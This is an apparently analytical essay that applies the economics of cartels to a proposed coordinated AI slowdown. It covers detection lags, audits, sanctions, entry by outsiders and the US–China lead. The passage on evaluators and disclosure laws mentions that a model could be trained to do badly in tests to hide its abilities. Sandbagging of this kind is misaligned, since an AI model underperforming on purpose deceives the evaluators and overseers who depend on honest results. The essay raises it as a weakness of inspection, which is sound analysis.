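| 1 period | 70% |
| 2 periods | 37% |
| 4 periods | 20% |
| Forever | 7% |

If leads continue to last only months, the prize for breaking away threatens an agreement much less. The record so far supports this view, but most of it comes from years when people did nearly all of the research, so it is weaker evidence about a company that automates research before its rivals do.

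The developers' decisions will depend on what they believe about that case. A company that is 90% sure nobody can gain a permanent lead would still cheat in the example, because a 10% chance is above the 7% threshold. Some people in government also believe in a decisive prize. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters," according to Axios.

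## Detecting and punishing a breach

The members of an agreement cannot punish a breach until they find out about it. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, made this the central problem of collusion. He assumed that firms want to collude and argued that secret price cuts prevent them. If members discover such cuts slowly, they have to settle for a price only slightly above the competitive one to keep the gain from cheating small.

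### Secret price cuts

A price cut wins business only if customers know about it, and they may tell rivals. Suppose rivals have a 1% chance of learning about a discount to any one customer. Their chance of learning about at least one of n such discounts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 discounts and almost 100% for 1,000. Stigler therefore expected colluding firms to keep to the agreed price for small buyers while secretly offering discounts to a few large ones.

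Sellers can't rely on large buyers to report secret discounts, because a buyer who reveals a discount may lose it, and some buyers invent offers to test the sellers. A seller accused of cheating will deny it or blame a disobedient subordinate. Stigler concluded that firms mostly have to infer cheating from lost sales. But customers also switch sellers for harmless reasons, so a small loss doesn't prove cheating. In one of his calculations, three sellers share a market in which 90% of buyers normally return to the same seller. With 20 buyers, a cheater can take extra business worth almost 15% of its normal sales from a rival before that rival suspects anything, compared with less than 3% when there are 400 buyers.

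This method works because a price cutter has to win customers to profit. An AI developer that secretly trains a stronger model needs no customers until the model is ready, and it may use the model only for its own research. Its rivals could therefore fall behind without losing any sales.

### How long a breach can stay secret

Friedman's condition assumes that the other firms discover a breach after one period. Suppose instead that the detection lag, the time between a breach and the moment the other members find out and respond, is L periods. The cheater earns D in each of those periods and N in every later one. Complying then pays at least as well as breaching if

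C/(1 − δ) ≥ [D(1 − δ^L) + δ^L N]/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ gives C ≥ D − δ^L(D − N), and therefore

δ^L ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

The right-hand side is the same fraction as before. The left-hand side shrinks as the lag grows, because punishment further in the future matters less today. In the running example, with profits of 10, 15 and 6 and a discount factor of 0.9, the fraction is 5/9, or about 0.56. The agreement holds with a lag of up to five periods and fails at six.

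The last column of the table adds the decisive lead from the earlier example, worth 500 in today's money. A company would cheat if its chance of winning that lead were higher than the figure in the column.

| Detection lag in periods | δ^L | Value of complying | Value of breaching without a decisive lead | Chance of a decisive lead above which cheating pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 100 | 69 | 7% |
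| 3 | 0.73 | 100 | 84 | 3.4% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 100 | 97 | 0.7% |
| 6 | 0.53 | 100 | 102 | Cheating pays anyway |

If no firm could gain a decisive lead, the firms in this example could tolerate a detection lag of almost six years at an interest rate of 10% a year, or 14 months at 50%. The possibility of a decisive lead makes slow detection much more dangerous, because a longer secret project is more likely to succeed and also needs a lower chance of success to be worthwhile.

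### Price wars when nobody cheated

Even after a long delay, the members may have only a hint that someone cheated. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares their problem to a dice game in which a player expects to lose about 15 of 50 rounds but loses 20. That could be bad luck, since an honest game would produce at least 20 losses about 8% of the time. Losing 40 of 100 rounds would be more suspicious, with a probability of about 2%, and losing 400 of 1,000 would be close to proof. But a cheater would keep profiting while the cartel waited for that much evidence.

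In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) modeled how firms could collude by following a simple rule, without waiting for proof of a breach.

1. They agree on a reduced output for each firm and on a trigger price.
2. Each firm sees the market price but not its rivals' output. The price also depends on demand, which changes at random and which no firm observes directly.
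3. As long as the price stays at or above the trigger, every firm keeps to its reduced output.
4. If the price falls below the trigger, all the firms return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods.
5. They then go back to their reduced output.

A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes a price war more likely. If the trigger price and the length of the price war are set correctly, no firm gains by cheating, so none cheats. Weak demand still sometimes pushes the price below the trigger and starts a price war. The firms know that nobody cheated, but they carry out the punishment because otherwise each could then overproduce without consequences.

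In the running example, suppose a warning sign appears in 5% of periods when everyone complies and in 50% when someone cheats. A price war must then last at least five periods to deter cheating. With five-period price wars, the firms spend about a fifth of their time in them even though nobody has cheated, and the agreement is worth about 94 to each firm instead of 100. If false alarms occur in 20% of periods, even a permanent price war won't deter cheating, because a firm that complies will probably end up in one soon anyway and so has little to lose.

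Better information therefore helps members catch more cheaters and avoid punishing honest members. Green and Porter's exact rule would suit AI developers poorly, because it assumes a stable industry in which firms choose only their output. But developers would still face the underlying difficulty if they could only guess why a rival had suddenly pulled ahead.

### The grain railroads

The Joint Executive Committee, the railroad cartel whose price wars Rotemberg and Saloner linked to booms, has become the standard test of this theory. It was legal at the time and set official freight rates and market shares. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether changes in costs and demand alone could explain the railroads' prices. He rejected that explanation in favor of one in which the railroads switched between collusion and competition.

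Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, report that the cartel was stable in 246 of the period's 328 weeks by Porter's estimate, but in only 203 according to the press of the day. When they repeated Porter's analysis using the press reports, freight rates were about 44% higher in stable weeks, other things being equal. Green and Porter describe a similar industry in which a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks.

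The causes of the price wars also fit the theory fairly well. *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (Ellison, 1994) found some support for it, and little sign that an unusual market share for one railroad had set off the price wars. Mariuzzo and Walsh traced the breakdowns to unexpected movements in New York grain prices rather than to seasonal changes in demand, which the railroads could foresee. This suggests that a cartel can survive repeated price wars, which may even hold it together. It does not prove that the railroads never cheated. The 43-week difference between the two counts shows how hard it is, even in hindsight, to tell when the agreement was working.

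### The sugar refiners

American sugar refiners preferred to investigate before punishing anyone. In December 1927, fourteen companies with nearly all the country's capacity for refining cane sugar founded a trade association, the Sugar Institute. Louis Placé, a vice president of the refiner McCahan, wrote more than 500 pages of candid notes on its meetings in 1929 and 1930.

The Institute's rules made discounts harder to hide but did not directly fix prices or market shares. Members had to announce their prices openly and could not offer quantity discounts. They had to report sales of damaged sugar, because a refiner could ship good sugar to a favored customer and invoice it as damaged. The Institute refused to let large buyers in Buffalo take delivery by barge, even if they paid the higher railroad rate, because barge shipments could conceal discounts. These rules made the refiners less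 efficient, but their markup as a share of the price more than doubled compared with the three years before.

The weekly meetings worked rather like a court. American, the largest refiner, accused Federal of secretly cutting its price by loading barges for free, and the two argued over what "free on board" meant. Another time, the Institute's investigators produced an invoice that seemed to show the refiner Godchaux selling to a forbidden broker. Placé examined it and decided it only reflected Godchaux's bookkeeping. Under a strict trigger rule, either dispute could have started a price war.

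When the members established a breach, they usually punished it lightly. The offender stopped, often after blaming a broker, and the matter ended there. If a company continued or broke a rule openly, the others did the same. For example, when one refiner lowered its rail rate, its rivals lowered theirs by the same amount. They threatened to abandon the rules only in parts of the South, where violations had become widespread.

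The refiners therefore tolerated some cheating rather than punish innocent members, as Green and Porter's firms do to prevent cheating. The refiners could be lenient because one secret discount could not put the others out of business. AI developers could be equally lenient about a late report or a mislabeled computing job, but a secret training run for the next generation of models might do lasting damage before the developers first met to discuss it.

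### Audits and buy-backs in convicted cartels

Stigler thought the best protection against secret price cuts was to fix market shares and inspect each member's output, although this would leave plenty of evidence for prosecutors. Many later cartels did it anyway. *How Do Cartels Operate?* (Harrington, 2006) covers about 20 cartels that the European Commission had condemned, most of them active in the 1980s and 1990s. Almost all had divided up sales as well as fixing prices, and they put much more effort into checking sales than prices.

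In the lysine cartel, an executive at the Japanese producer Ajinomoto collected every company's sales figures each month and handed out a scorecard at the quarterly meetings. Makers of citric acid reported their tonnage by the seventh of each month. Each member had a reason to underreport its sales, so some cartels looked for independent evidence. The American producer ADM told its lysine partners that Swiss accountants audited its citric acid figures every year. In the cartel for sorbates, a group of food preservatives, Japan's export statistics showed that the Japanese producers were leaving out some of their sales.

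Audits did not stop members of the lysine cartel from lying. Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons of lysine from the auditors, and the Korean producer Cheil consistently understated its sales. The cartel was still highly effective once its members had agreed on quotas in late 1993, so the figures did not have to be perfect. Equally imperfect audits may miss too much in an agreement among AI companies, because a hidden AI project could speed up everything its owner does afterward, whereas a hidden ton of lysine only adds one ton to the market.

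Several cartels required members to compensate one another. In the citric acid cartel, a company that exceeded its quota had to buy product the next year from companies that had fallen short. At the end of 1991, Haarmann & Reimer was supposed to buy 7,000 tons from ADM but was reluctant to do so. A Hoffmann-La Roche executive who chaired the group warned that refusing would destroy the trust the cartel depended on, and Haarmann & Reimer eventually made the purchase. The members also tried to avoid such purchases by watching the monthly figures and asking any company ahead of its quota to slow down.

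Harrington points out that a cheater who only has to give back its extra sales doesn't suffer much. He suspects that the threat of a price war made members pay this compensation. Some threats were explicit. Suppliers of industrial gases kept lists of a rival's customers to target in retaliation, and one company's documents referred to a "balance of terror". Levenstein's *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?* found that information and the ability to design rewards and punishments affected the success of a bromine cartel between 1885 and 1914.

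Harrington warns that the cartels authorities catch may be the less effective ones, and that his evidence comes mainly from the prosecution. The cases still show that rivals can exchange figures, correct small breaches and settle disputes without starting a price war each time. But the companies in these cartels had something easy to count, and they met often enough to argue over the figures.

### What rivals can see of AI development

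Anyone can test a released AI model, time its answers and read its price list. Large data centers are hard to hide because they need land, permits and huge amounts of electricity. Financial documents such as Anthropic's S-1 show how much computing power a company has ordered. But a developer's rivals cannot easily tell whether the chips in its data centers are serving customers or training a new model.

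Companies in an agreement usually cannot see each other's training runs in progress, unreleased models, algorithmic advances or internal use of new models. They find out when a company publishes something, an employee talks or a product appears. OpenAI shifted computing power away from the Astra models in August but disclosed this only in September. Its pretraining loss began improving faster in about February, but it published the figures only in November. If that improvement had broken an agreement, OpenAI could have had a nine-month head start.

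Employees may be the most likely source of an early warning. If each person who knows about a secret project has a 1% chance of revealing it, Stigler's formula gives a 63% chance of exposure for a project with 100 people but only about 10% for one with ten. If AI agents take over more of the research, fewer people will have to know about a project, which lowers the chance of exposure.

A surprisingly strong AI model is also an ambiguous clue, much like a low price in Green and Porter's cartel model. Its developer may have exceeded a limit on computing power, or may have found a better method, as Magic did. If an agreement lifted every limit for six months whenever a member released a model stronger than expected, a lucky discovery could restart the race.

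A cartel member that secretly cuts its prices makes money immediately, but a company that secretly starts one of the largest training runs spends money for three or four months before it has a finished model. If the other members discover the run in its first few weeks, they can respond before the cheater has gained much. They may get no such warning if the cheater develops a better algorithm instead.

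### Evaluators, computing records and disclosure laws

Tens of thousands of people signed a 2023 letter asking AI labs to pause training for six months. No lab did, and Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. Developers now have several possible ways to check on one another. These differ in what they would reveal and how quickly.

| Method | What it could reveal | How soon | What could stay hidden |
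|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Training plans, unreleased models and internal use | Possibly within days | Projects the company keeps from them |
| Reports on computing power | How much of it goes to capabilities research | About two weeks, plus the audit | Mislabeled jobs, unreported chips and better algorithms |
| Disclosure laws | New releases, serious incidents and some large models | Within weeks, or only at release | Most internal research |

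**Embedded evaluators** could see the most. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with them and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps across the industry. He also wants a law to require them. An evaluator with an employee's access could notice preparations for a forbidden run before it started. But a few outsiders cannot follow every project at a large company, and managers could hide the most sensitive one from them. The evaluators would also need permission to report a breach to the other members or a shared auditor, because reporting only to the company's own management would not inform its rivals.

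Reports on computing power would be easier to compare across companies. Under Dean and Larsen's plan, companies would report totals every two weeks, so a large training run should show up long before it finished, provided that the company logged it honestly. An auditor could check the totals against chip purchases and electricity use, just as the sorbates producers' sales reports could be checked against export statistics. This would catch a large unreported project more easily than a small one.

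**Disclosure laws** cover even companies that refuse to join an agreement, but legislators designed the present ones for other purposes. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, but a company can do months of secret research before a release. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires earlier notice. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the law's threshold, normally more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training. But the notice goes to the regulator and does not show rivals whether the model exceeds an agreed limit.

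Inspectors may also misjudge what they see. Chassang and Ortner warn that complex programs are hard to audit, citing the Volkswagen scandal, in which software kept cars' emissions low during tests but not on the road. An AI company could similarly hide a model's abilities by training it to do badly in tests. Records of the computing power used to train the model would provide a partial check, so evaluations and computing reports are more useful together than separately.

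### Why a return to racing is a weak threat

Under the grim trigger strategy, once the members are sure that someone has cheated, they return to open competition for good. In a price cartel, this reduces the members' profits but gives customers lower prices. If AI developers resumed their race in response to cheating, they would bring back the danger that led them to slow down.

The danger of racing makes a return to racing a harsher punishment but a less credible threat. In the running example, a permanent race is worth 60 to each company. If each period of racing also carried a 5% chance of a disaster that ended all future profits, the race would be worth only about 41. A potential cheater would have more to fear, but the honest companies would also lose more by carrying out the punishment. The temptation to forgive a breach, which Farrell and Maskin pointed out, is therefore even stronger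 than in a price cartel.

The economist Dilip Abreu showed that a punishment can be short if it is harsh enough and cooperation resumes afterward. Suppose that after a breach, the two mining companies each sell 50 tons for one month. The price falls to $20 and each earns $1,000, which is less than the $1,600 it earns in ordinary competition. The next month, each goes back to selling 30 tons and earning $1,800. If either company refuses to take part in the punishment, they start it again.

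The most profitable breach earns a company an extra $225 and costs it $800 the following month. During the punishment, a company could also gain $225 by selling only 35 tons, but the punishment would then start again and cost it another $800. Either way, cheating doesn't pay if the discount factor is at least 225/800, or 0.28. With the threat of permanent ordinary competition, the discount factor had to be at least 0.53. Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti extended the idea to markets where firms see only a noisy signal. In a passage quoted in *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), Pearce explains that a milder punishment that begins at weaker evidence is usually less efficient because it is a less accurate test of whether firms behaved well.

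For AI developers, a punishment worse than ordinary competition might mean spending more on training and releasing models sooner than they would in an open race. The punishment might last only a few months, but the developers might not be able to take back a dangerous model. Abreu's method is therefore little use for a safety agreement unless the members can find a severe punishment that does not speed up AI development.

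A better approach is to make only the cheater hold back. Suppose the cheater complies for one period while its partner competes freely, so the cheater earns 2 and the partner 15, and then both return to cooperation. At a discount factor of 0.9, the punishment is worth 2 + 0.9 × 100 = 92 to the cheater. Breaching is therefore worth 15 + 0.9 × 92 = 97.8, compared with 100 for complying. Refusing the punishment for one period and then accepting it is worth 6 + 0.9 × 92 = 88.8, so the cheater does better to accept it immediately. The partner has no reason to forgive the breach, because it gets 105 from the punishment and only 100 from skipping it.

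The buy-backs in the citric acid cartel worked similarly, since the offender gave business to the others. An AI company that ran ahead could stop its capabilities research while the rest continued at the agreed pace. This would reduce its lead without starting a general race. But the others would need a way to verify that it had stopped, and another sanction if it refused.

### Sanctions that keep the slowdown in place

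The members could stop sharing research with a company that breaks the agreement. This would hurt the company most if the research helped it build better products. If the research were mainly about safety, withholding it could leave the fastest company with the least protection, so the members should probably keep sharing urgent safety findings even with a cheater.

Customers could reduce the offender's revenue without anyone training a larger model. Large businesses or government agencies might buy only from developers that an independent auditor had approved. A company might still accept the lost sales if it expected a decisive lead or earned most of its money elsewhere. Restricting the offender's supply of new chips or rented computing power would limit its research more directly, but this would work only if suppliers cooperated, and it would do little about chips the company already owned.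 Competition law may also forbid some joint boycotts of this kind.

Fines are the easiest sanction to adjust. In the running example, with a detection lag of six periods, breaching was worth about 102 and complying was worth 100. A fine of a little more than 4 on discovery would make complying the better choice. Even with one-period detection and a 10% chance of a decisive lead, a fine of about 15 after one period would remove the gain from breaching, as long as a successful cheater also had to pay.

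An open safety agreement, if lawful, could ask a court to collect its fines, which an illegal cartel cannot do. Each developer could sign a contract with a shared auditor and deposit money with a bank in advance, which it would forfeit if an arbitrator found a breach. The deposit would solve the problem of collecting from a winner, but the companies would have to trust the arbitrator and agree on the amount, and an amount that deterred a small company might not deter Google.

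A government can use stronger measures, such as inspecting companies without their consent, imposing fines and ordering them to stop a training run. Amodei wants legislation to provide this kind of power. Felstead's preferred solution, a law requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, would also mean that deterrence no longer depended on companies' willingness to punish a rival by restarting a dangerous race.

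Governments can still be slow or reluctant to act. If the fine for the six-period breach came 20 periods after discovery instead of immediately, it would have to be about eight times as large to have the same effect. A fine also can't undo a dangerous release. An order to stop the run would be more valuable, but only if the government learned about the run while it was in progress.

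## Entry and rivals outside the agreement

Fines and deposits can discipline only companies that have joined the agreement or that a government can reach. Firms outside the agreement have promised nothing, and the members' restraint gives them a reason to expand.

### How a fringe undoes a cartel

Suppose a third company owns land near the two mines, but its ore costs $40 a ton to dig. While the two mining companies compete, they sell 40 tons each and the price is $40, so a new pit would make no profit. When they agree to sell 30 tons each, the price rises to $60 and the pit becomes profitable. The third company makes its largest profit, $100, by digging 10 tons, which lowers the price to $50.

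The two members have kept their promises, but each now earns $1,500 instead of $1,800. That is less than the $1,600 each earned when they competed. Changing their quotas to allow for the outsider would raise their profits to at most $1,512.50 each. In Friedman's terms, C has fallen below N, so no discount factor is high enough to keep the agreement going.

Even a smaller pit would weaken the agreement. If the outsider could dig only five tons, each member would earn $1,650, and the critical discount factor would rise from 0.53 to 0.76. At about seven tons, complying would no longer be worthwhile at any discount factor.

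An AI slowdown does not directly raise prices, so it would attract outsiders in a different way. If the leaders' models improve more slowly, a follower's next model compares better with theirs, and the follower wins customers it would otherwise have lost. Investors and researchers who want faster progress may also move to companies outside the agreement. Unlike a price cartel, however, a slowdown could also discourage entry if the members shifted chips from research to serving customers, as in Dean and Larsen's illustration, and cut their prices.

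### How often entry ends a cartel

Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, compared many earlier studies of cartels and found that average duration ranged from 3.7 to 10 years across the samples. They also examined case studies of 19 industries, covering 50 cartel episodes with a median length of six years. Many cartels collapsed within a year, but the diamond cartel lasted a century before its first breakdown.

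The table compares why cartels broke down in three of these samples and in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010), which covers 81 international cartels convicted in the United States or Europe since 1990. Wars and other outside events account for many of the remaining cases.

| Sample | Entry or substitute products | Cheating or disagreement | Legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 international cartels, 1888–1984 | 33% | 33% | Not counted separately |
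| 71 international cartels, 1920–1939 | 16% | 24% | 18% |
| 50 episodes in 19 industries | Just over a third | Under 10% for cheating, about a quarter for failed bargaining | Just over 10% |
| 81 cartels convicted since 1990 | 9% | 7% | 81%, including confessions |

In the case studies, entry ended far more cartels than cheating did. The counts were closer among the 81 convicted cartels, which lasted 8.1 years on average. Growth of rivals outside the cartel ended seven of them, and cheating ended six. Both numbers are small because legal action ended most of the cartels first. Harrington and Wei warn in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us* that discovered cartels may not be typical of all cartels.

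Outsiders may have caused more of the breakdowns than the last row suggests. In 17 of the 81 cases, a member confessed in return for leniency, and another 13 cases grew out of investigations into other cartels. Rhône-Poulenc, already under indictment over vitamins, gave the authorities evidence about a cartel in methionine, an animal feed additive. Monsanto, a large and growing producer, had refused to join that cartel, which no longer had much effect on prices. Rhône-Poulenc didn't mention its cartel in another chemical, methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the entire world market. Levenstein and Suslow concluded that Rhône-Poulenc had given up an unprofitable cartel while protecting a profitable one.

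Entry can also happen quickly. Chinese producers' share of the world market for vitamin B6 rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the cartel's members abandoned their agreement in 1994.

More than a third of the 81 cartels tried to keep outsiders out. They bought competitors, refused to license technology or started price wars against particular entrants. Members of a cartel in electrical carbon products refused to sell graphite to an East German competitor and undercut its prices with every customer. It is unclear whether such tactics worked. Levenstein and Suslow write that cartels using them were somewhat less likely to collapse, but their estimates put the risk of collapse at about twice that of cartels that didn't, and most of these estimates are not statistically significant. Cartels under threat probably use such tactics most.

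Amodei hopes a slowdown would gain an extra year or two, less than most of these cartels lasted, but entry becomes more likely the longer outsiders have to respond. Levenstein and Suslow also cite an argument that established firms in a cartel adopt new inventions more slowly than newcomers. AI developers that agreed to slow down would be giving newcomers that advantage on purpose.

### What keeps newcomers away from the frontier

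The most obvious barrier to entry is money. Anthropic has committed about $900 billion, mostly for computing, which is far more than a startup could raise. A newcomer would not need to match all of that, since much of the capacity will serve customers or train later models. But it would have to pay for at least one very large training run before it had a comparable product to sell.

Even a well-funded newcomer needs chips. In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic described limited computing power as the main obstacle to Chinese developers keeping up. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor in the gap between the US and China. Anthropic competes with these developers and lobbies for stricter export controls, so it has an interest in this argument.

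An independent estimate in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) also gives the United States a large advantage, with about nine times China's total AI computing power. One leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart.

Data centers take time to build, but a newcomer can rent space in an existing one. Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers use smuggled chips and access American computing power through data centers in other countries, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

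Skilled researchers are harder to replace, because few people have experience with the largest training runs. According to gw, even OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Data is a weaker barrier because anyone can collect public web pages, although established companies also have records of how millions of customers use their models.

### What lets newcomers follow

Following the leading AI developers costs much less than taking their place. The transformer, the basic design behind most large language models, has been public since Google researchers described it in 2017. Developers now keep more of their methods secret, but a newcomer can still start from years of published research.

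Employees also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Schulman, who signed the July letter, helped found OpenAI and then worked at Anthropic before joining Thinking Machines. A slowdown could prompt more researchers to leave for companies outside the agreement, where they could work faster.

**Distillation** means training one model to imitate the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which saves much of the work of discovering how to produce them. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Decoder. OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice.

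**Open-weight models** have publicly available trained parameters, so anyone can run and modify them. A newcomer can improve one instead of paying for pretraining. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) reports three billion downloads in six months for Qwen, a Chinese family of open-weight models. Downloads overstate the number of users, since one developer can download a model many times, but they show how easily such models spread.

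Leavy also points out that open-weight models conflict with Amodei's plan, which he reads as requiring an owner who can withdraw a model if something goes wrong. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once other people have copies. If the members of an agreement stopped publishing weights and Chinese developers continued, newcomers would build on the Chinese models.

Chinese developers have already used these routes to join the competition. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei counted three to five American companies that could build models at or near the frontier, and one in China. By April 2026, Chinese models were four of the six most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* attributes the Chinese models' popularity to low prices and demand for capable open models. OpenRouter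 handles only part of the market, so its ranking is a poor measure of total revenue.

### Measuring how far behind the followers are

Parrack estimated in October 2026 that the American lead in AI research was a few months. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so they probably trail the leading models by about as much.

A lag in months measures how much later one model reaches the same score as another. Suppose the best American model scored 60 on a test in January and a newer one scored 62 in June. If the best Chinese model first reached 60 in June, it was five months behind, although its score was only 3% lower. Asia Society was comparing scores when it described the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year in 2026 as within a few percent of the American leaders, so its description is compatible with a lag of several months.

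Both measures depend on which models researchers compare and which tests they use. If an American company has a stronger model that it uses only internally, the real lag is longer than the lag between public models. A follower that prepares its model for well-known tests will seem closer than it is. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a "lead in AI" refers to, how large the lead has to be and how long it has to last. China might be months behind on the best language model but ahead in using AI in factories.

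The same lag in months also means a larger difference in capability when progress speeds up.

### Meta as an outsider

Meta was not among the four companies whose leaders spoke in favor of pacing on September 12. Its chief scientist had signed the July letter, but the letter did not limit how fast Meta could train and release models.

The usual barriers to entry would not stop Meta. It already has data centers, chips and experienced researchers, and its advertising business can pay for more. If the other four slowed down and Meta did not, Meta's growth could make their restraint pointless, as the growth of another large producer, Monsanto, did for the methionine cartel.

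Meta could also help other outsiders. Between 2023 and 2025 it published the weights of several generations of Llama models. If it did the same with a model near the frontier, every company outside the agreement could start from that model.

Unlike a Chinese developer, Meta is subject to American law, so legislation of the kind Amodei wants could make it slow down along with the others. A voluntary agreement among the four could not force Meta to slow down, which is a weakness in Sacks's challenge to OpenAI and Anthropic to act without waiting for the government.

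### Slowing down by no more than the lead

A US law would still leave Chinese developers free to continue. Amodei wrote in September that pacing in democracies "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes". Slowing down by more than that lead, he argued, would let projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party pull ahead and endanger national security. In November, he said one reason he rejected a complete pause was the need to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first.

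Berkowitz reported that Sacks and other critics argued on September 12 that a slowdown would let adversaries without such safety concerns catch up. He also noted that nobody in China seemed to be having a similar change of heart. To these critics, even a delay shorter than the US lead gives up an advantage the country may need later.

To illustrate Amodei's limit, suppose the leaders are nine months ahead, meaning the followers would need nine months at full speed to reach the leaders' present level. Both groups normally make one month of progress per month. The leaders then slow to half speed while the followers stay at full speed.

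The gap shrinks by half a month every month, so the followers catch up after 18 months. By then the leaders have made only nine months of progress, which puts them nine months behind where they would otherwise have been. If the leaders slowed by a different amount, the catch-up time would change, but their delay at that point would still be nine months, the same as their original lead.

The gap closes more slowly if the followers depend on the leaders. Suppose half of the followers' normal progress comes from copying the leaders, and this half slows in proportion to the leaders' progress. If the leaders go at half speed, then each month the followers make half a month of progress from their own research and a quarter of a month from copying. The leaders make half a month of progress in that time, so the gap shrinks by only a quarter of a month.

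| Leaders' speed | Time to draw level without copying | Total delay | Time to draw level if half the progress comes from copying | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 36 months | 9 months | 72 months | 18 months |
| 50% | 18 months | 9 months | 36 months | 18 months |
| Complete stop | 9 months | 9 months | 18 months | 18 months |

If the followers get half of their progress from copying the leaders, the leaders can delay twice as long before losing their lead. The longest possible delay is the lead divided by the share of progress that the followers make on their own. With a four-month lead, it would be four months without copying and eight months with it. Leaders who wanted to keep some of their lead would have to end the delay sooner.

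The main reply to Sacks is that coordinated pacing by American companies would probably also slow open models from the rest of the world. *America First*, an essay written after a release by Moonshot, suggests this but acknowledges that it is speculation. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes the Chinese strategy as "fast follow". It also finds no strong evidence that DeepSeek or Moonshot's Kimi K2 uses computing power more efficiently than American models.

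Parrack's figures allow a rough estimate of how much Chinese labs may be copying. He estimates that a leading American lab's extra computing power could make its research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese counterpart's at equal capability. On its own, the Chinese lab would then progress at about 53% of the American speed and fall further behind. If the gap is steady, the remaining 47% must come from elsewhere, and copying is a likely source. That share is close to the half assumed in the example. However, the gap may not be steady, and Chinese labs may have useful methods of their own.

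Followers also have a stock of older advances to copy. Suppose a slowdown takes nine months to affect their copying. In that time they halve the gap, and they then need another 18 months to close the rest. They would draw level after 27 months instead of 36, so the leaders could delay by only 13.5 months before losing their lead. Once level, however, the followers have little left to copy and must rely on their own research to move ahead.

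The leaders could also protect their lead by releasing models less often, because outsiders cannot distill a model they cannot use. *America First* suggests that this could delay the public's access to new capabilities without slowing development inside the companies as much. But less frequent releases would do little about the danger from AI systems that speed up research before anyone outside the companies has seen them.

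Parrack argues that the United States can slow down without falling behind even if its research lead is short, because its lead in computing power is worth several years. A US lab with 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese rival could give up part of its research and still keep pace. If it followed Dean and Larsen's illustrative cap and used about 20% of its computing power for capabilities research, it would still have about 1.1 times as much for that research as a Chinese lab that used 64% of its own. The US lab would fall behind under a much stricter cap, and could also fall behind if China combined several companies' chips in one project.

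He also thinks a slower pace may set companies back less than it seems. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and more careful work might have prevented some of those delays. A slowdown would also give American companies time to improve their security. If a foreign government stole the weights of the best American model, it could erase most of the American lead overnight, however fast the companies had been moving.

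The limit would disappear if China slowed down too. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November. The two countries could use it to warn each other about accidents, but it would not limit how fast either one builds AI.

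## Where slowing down for safety differs from fixing prices

A price cartel and an AI slowdown can fail for the same reasons, but different people gain when they succeed. This affects how hard the members will work to keep the agreement.

### Who gains and who pays

When the two mining companies collude, they sell 60 tons at $60 instead of 80 tons at $40. Customers pay $20 more for each ton they still buy, or $1,200. They also lose about $200 of benefit from the 20 tons they no longer buy, which they valued at between $40 and $60 a ton. Customers therefore lose about $1,400 in total, while the companies' joint profit rises by $400, from $3,200 to $3,600.

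All of that $400 goes to the members, which gives them a reason to hold weekly meetings and check one another's sales. A slowdown that prevents a disaster mostly protects people who have no connection with the companies. Economists call this an externality, an effect on people who took no part in the decision. Suppose one developer's restraint spares the world an expected loss of 1,000, of which 10 would have fallen on the developer. The developer will break the agreement for any profit above 10, even though everyone else then bears an expected loss of 990.

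Much of the harm from a slowdown also falls on outsiders, who have to wait longer for any benefits AI brings. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and wrote in September that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, a year's delay would mean many deaths that could have been prevented.

A slowdown also makes customers wait longer for better models. In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). The plaintiffs say the coordination could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, 2026). Subscribers would lose more if the companies also stopped competing on price and service.

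A cartel member can see its extra profit every month. A developer that holds back may never learn whether its restraint prevented anything.

### Adding the risk of disaster to the running example

In the running example, a company with a 10% chance of winning a decisive lead can expect 113.6 from a breach, compared with 100 for complying. This leaves out the danger that prompted the slowdown. Suppose a breach also adds a probability p of a disaster that would cost the company K. The breach is then worth

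113.6 − pK,

and the company complies if pK is at least 13.6.

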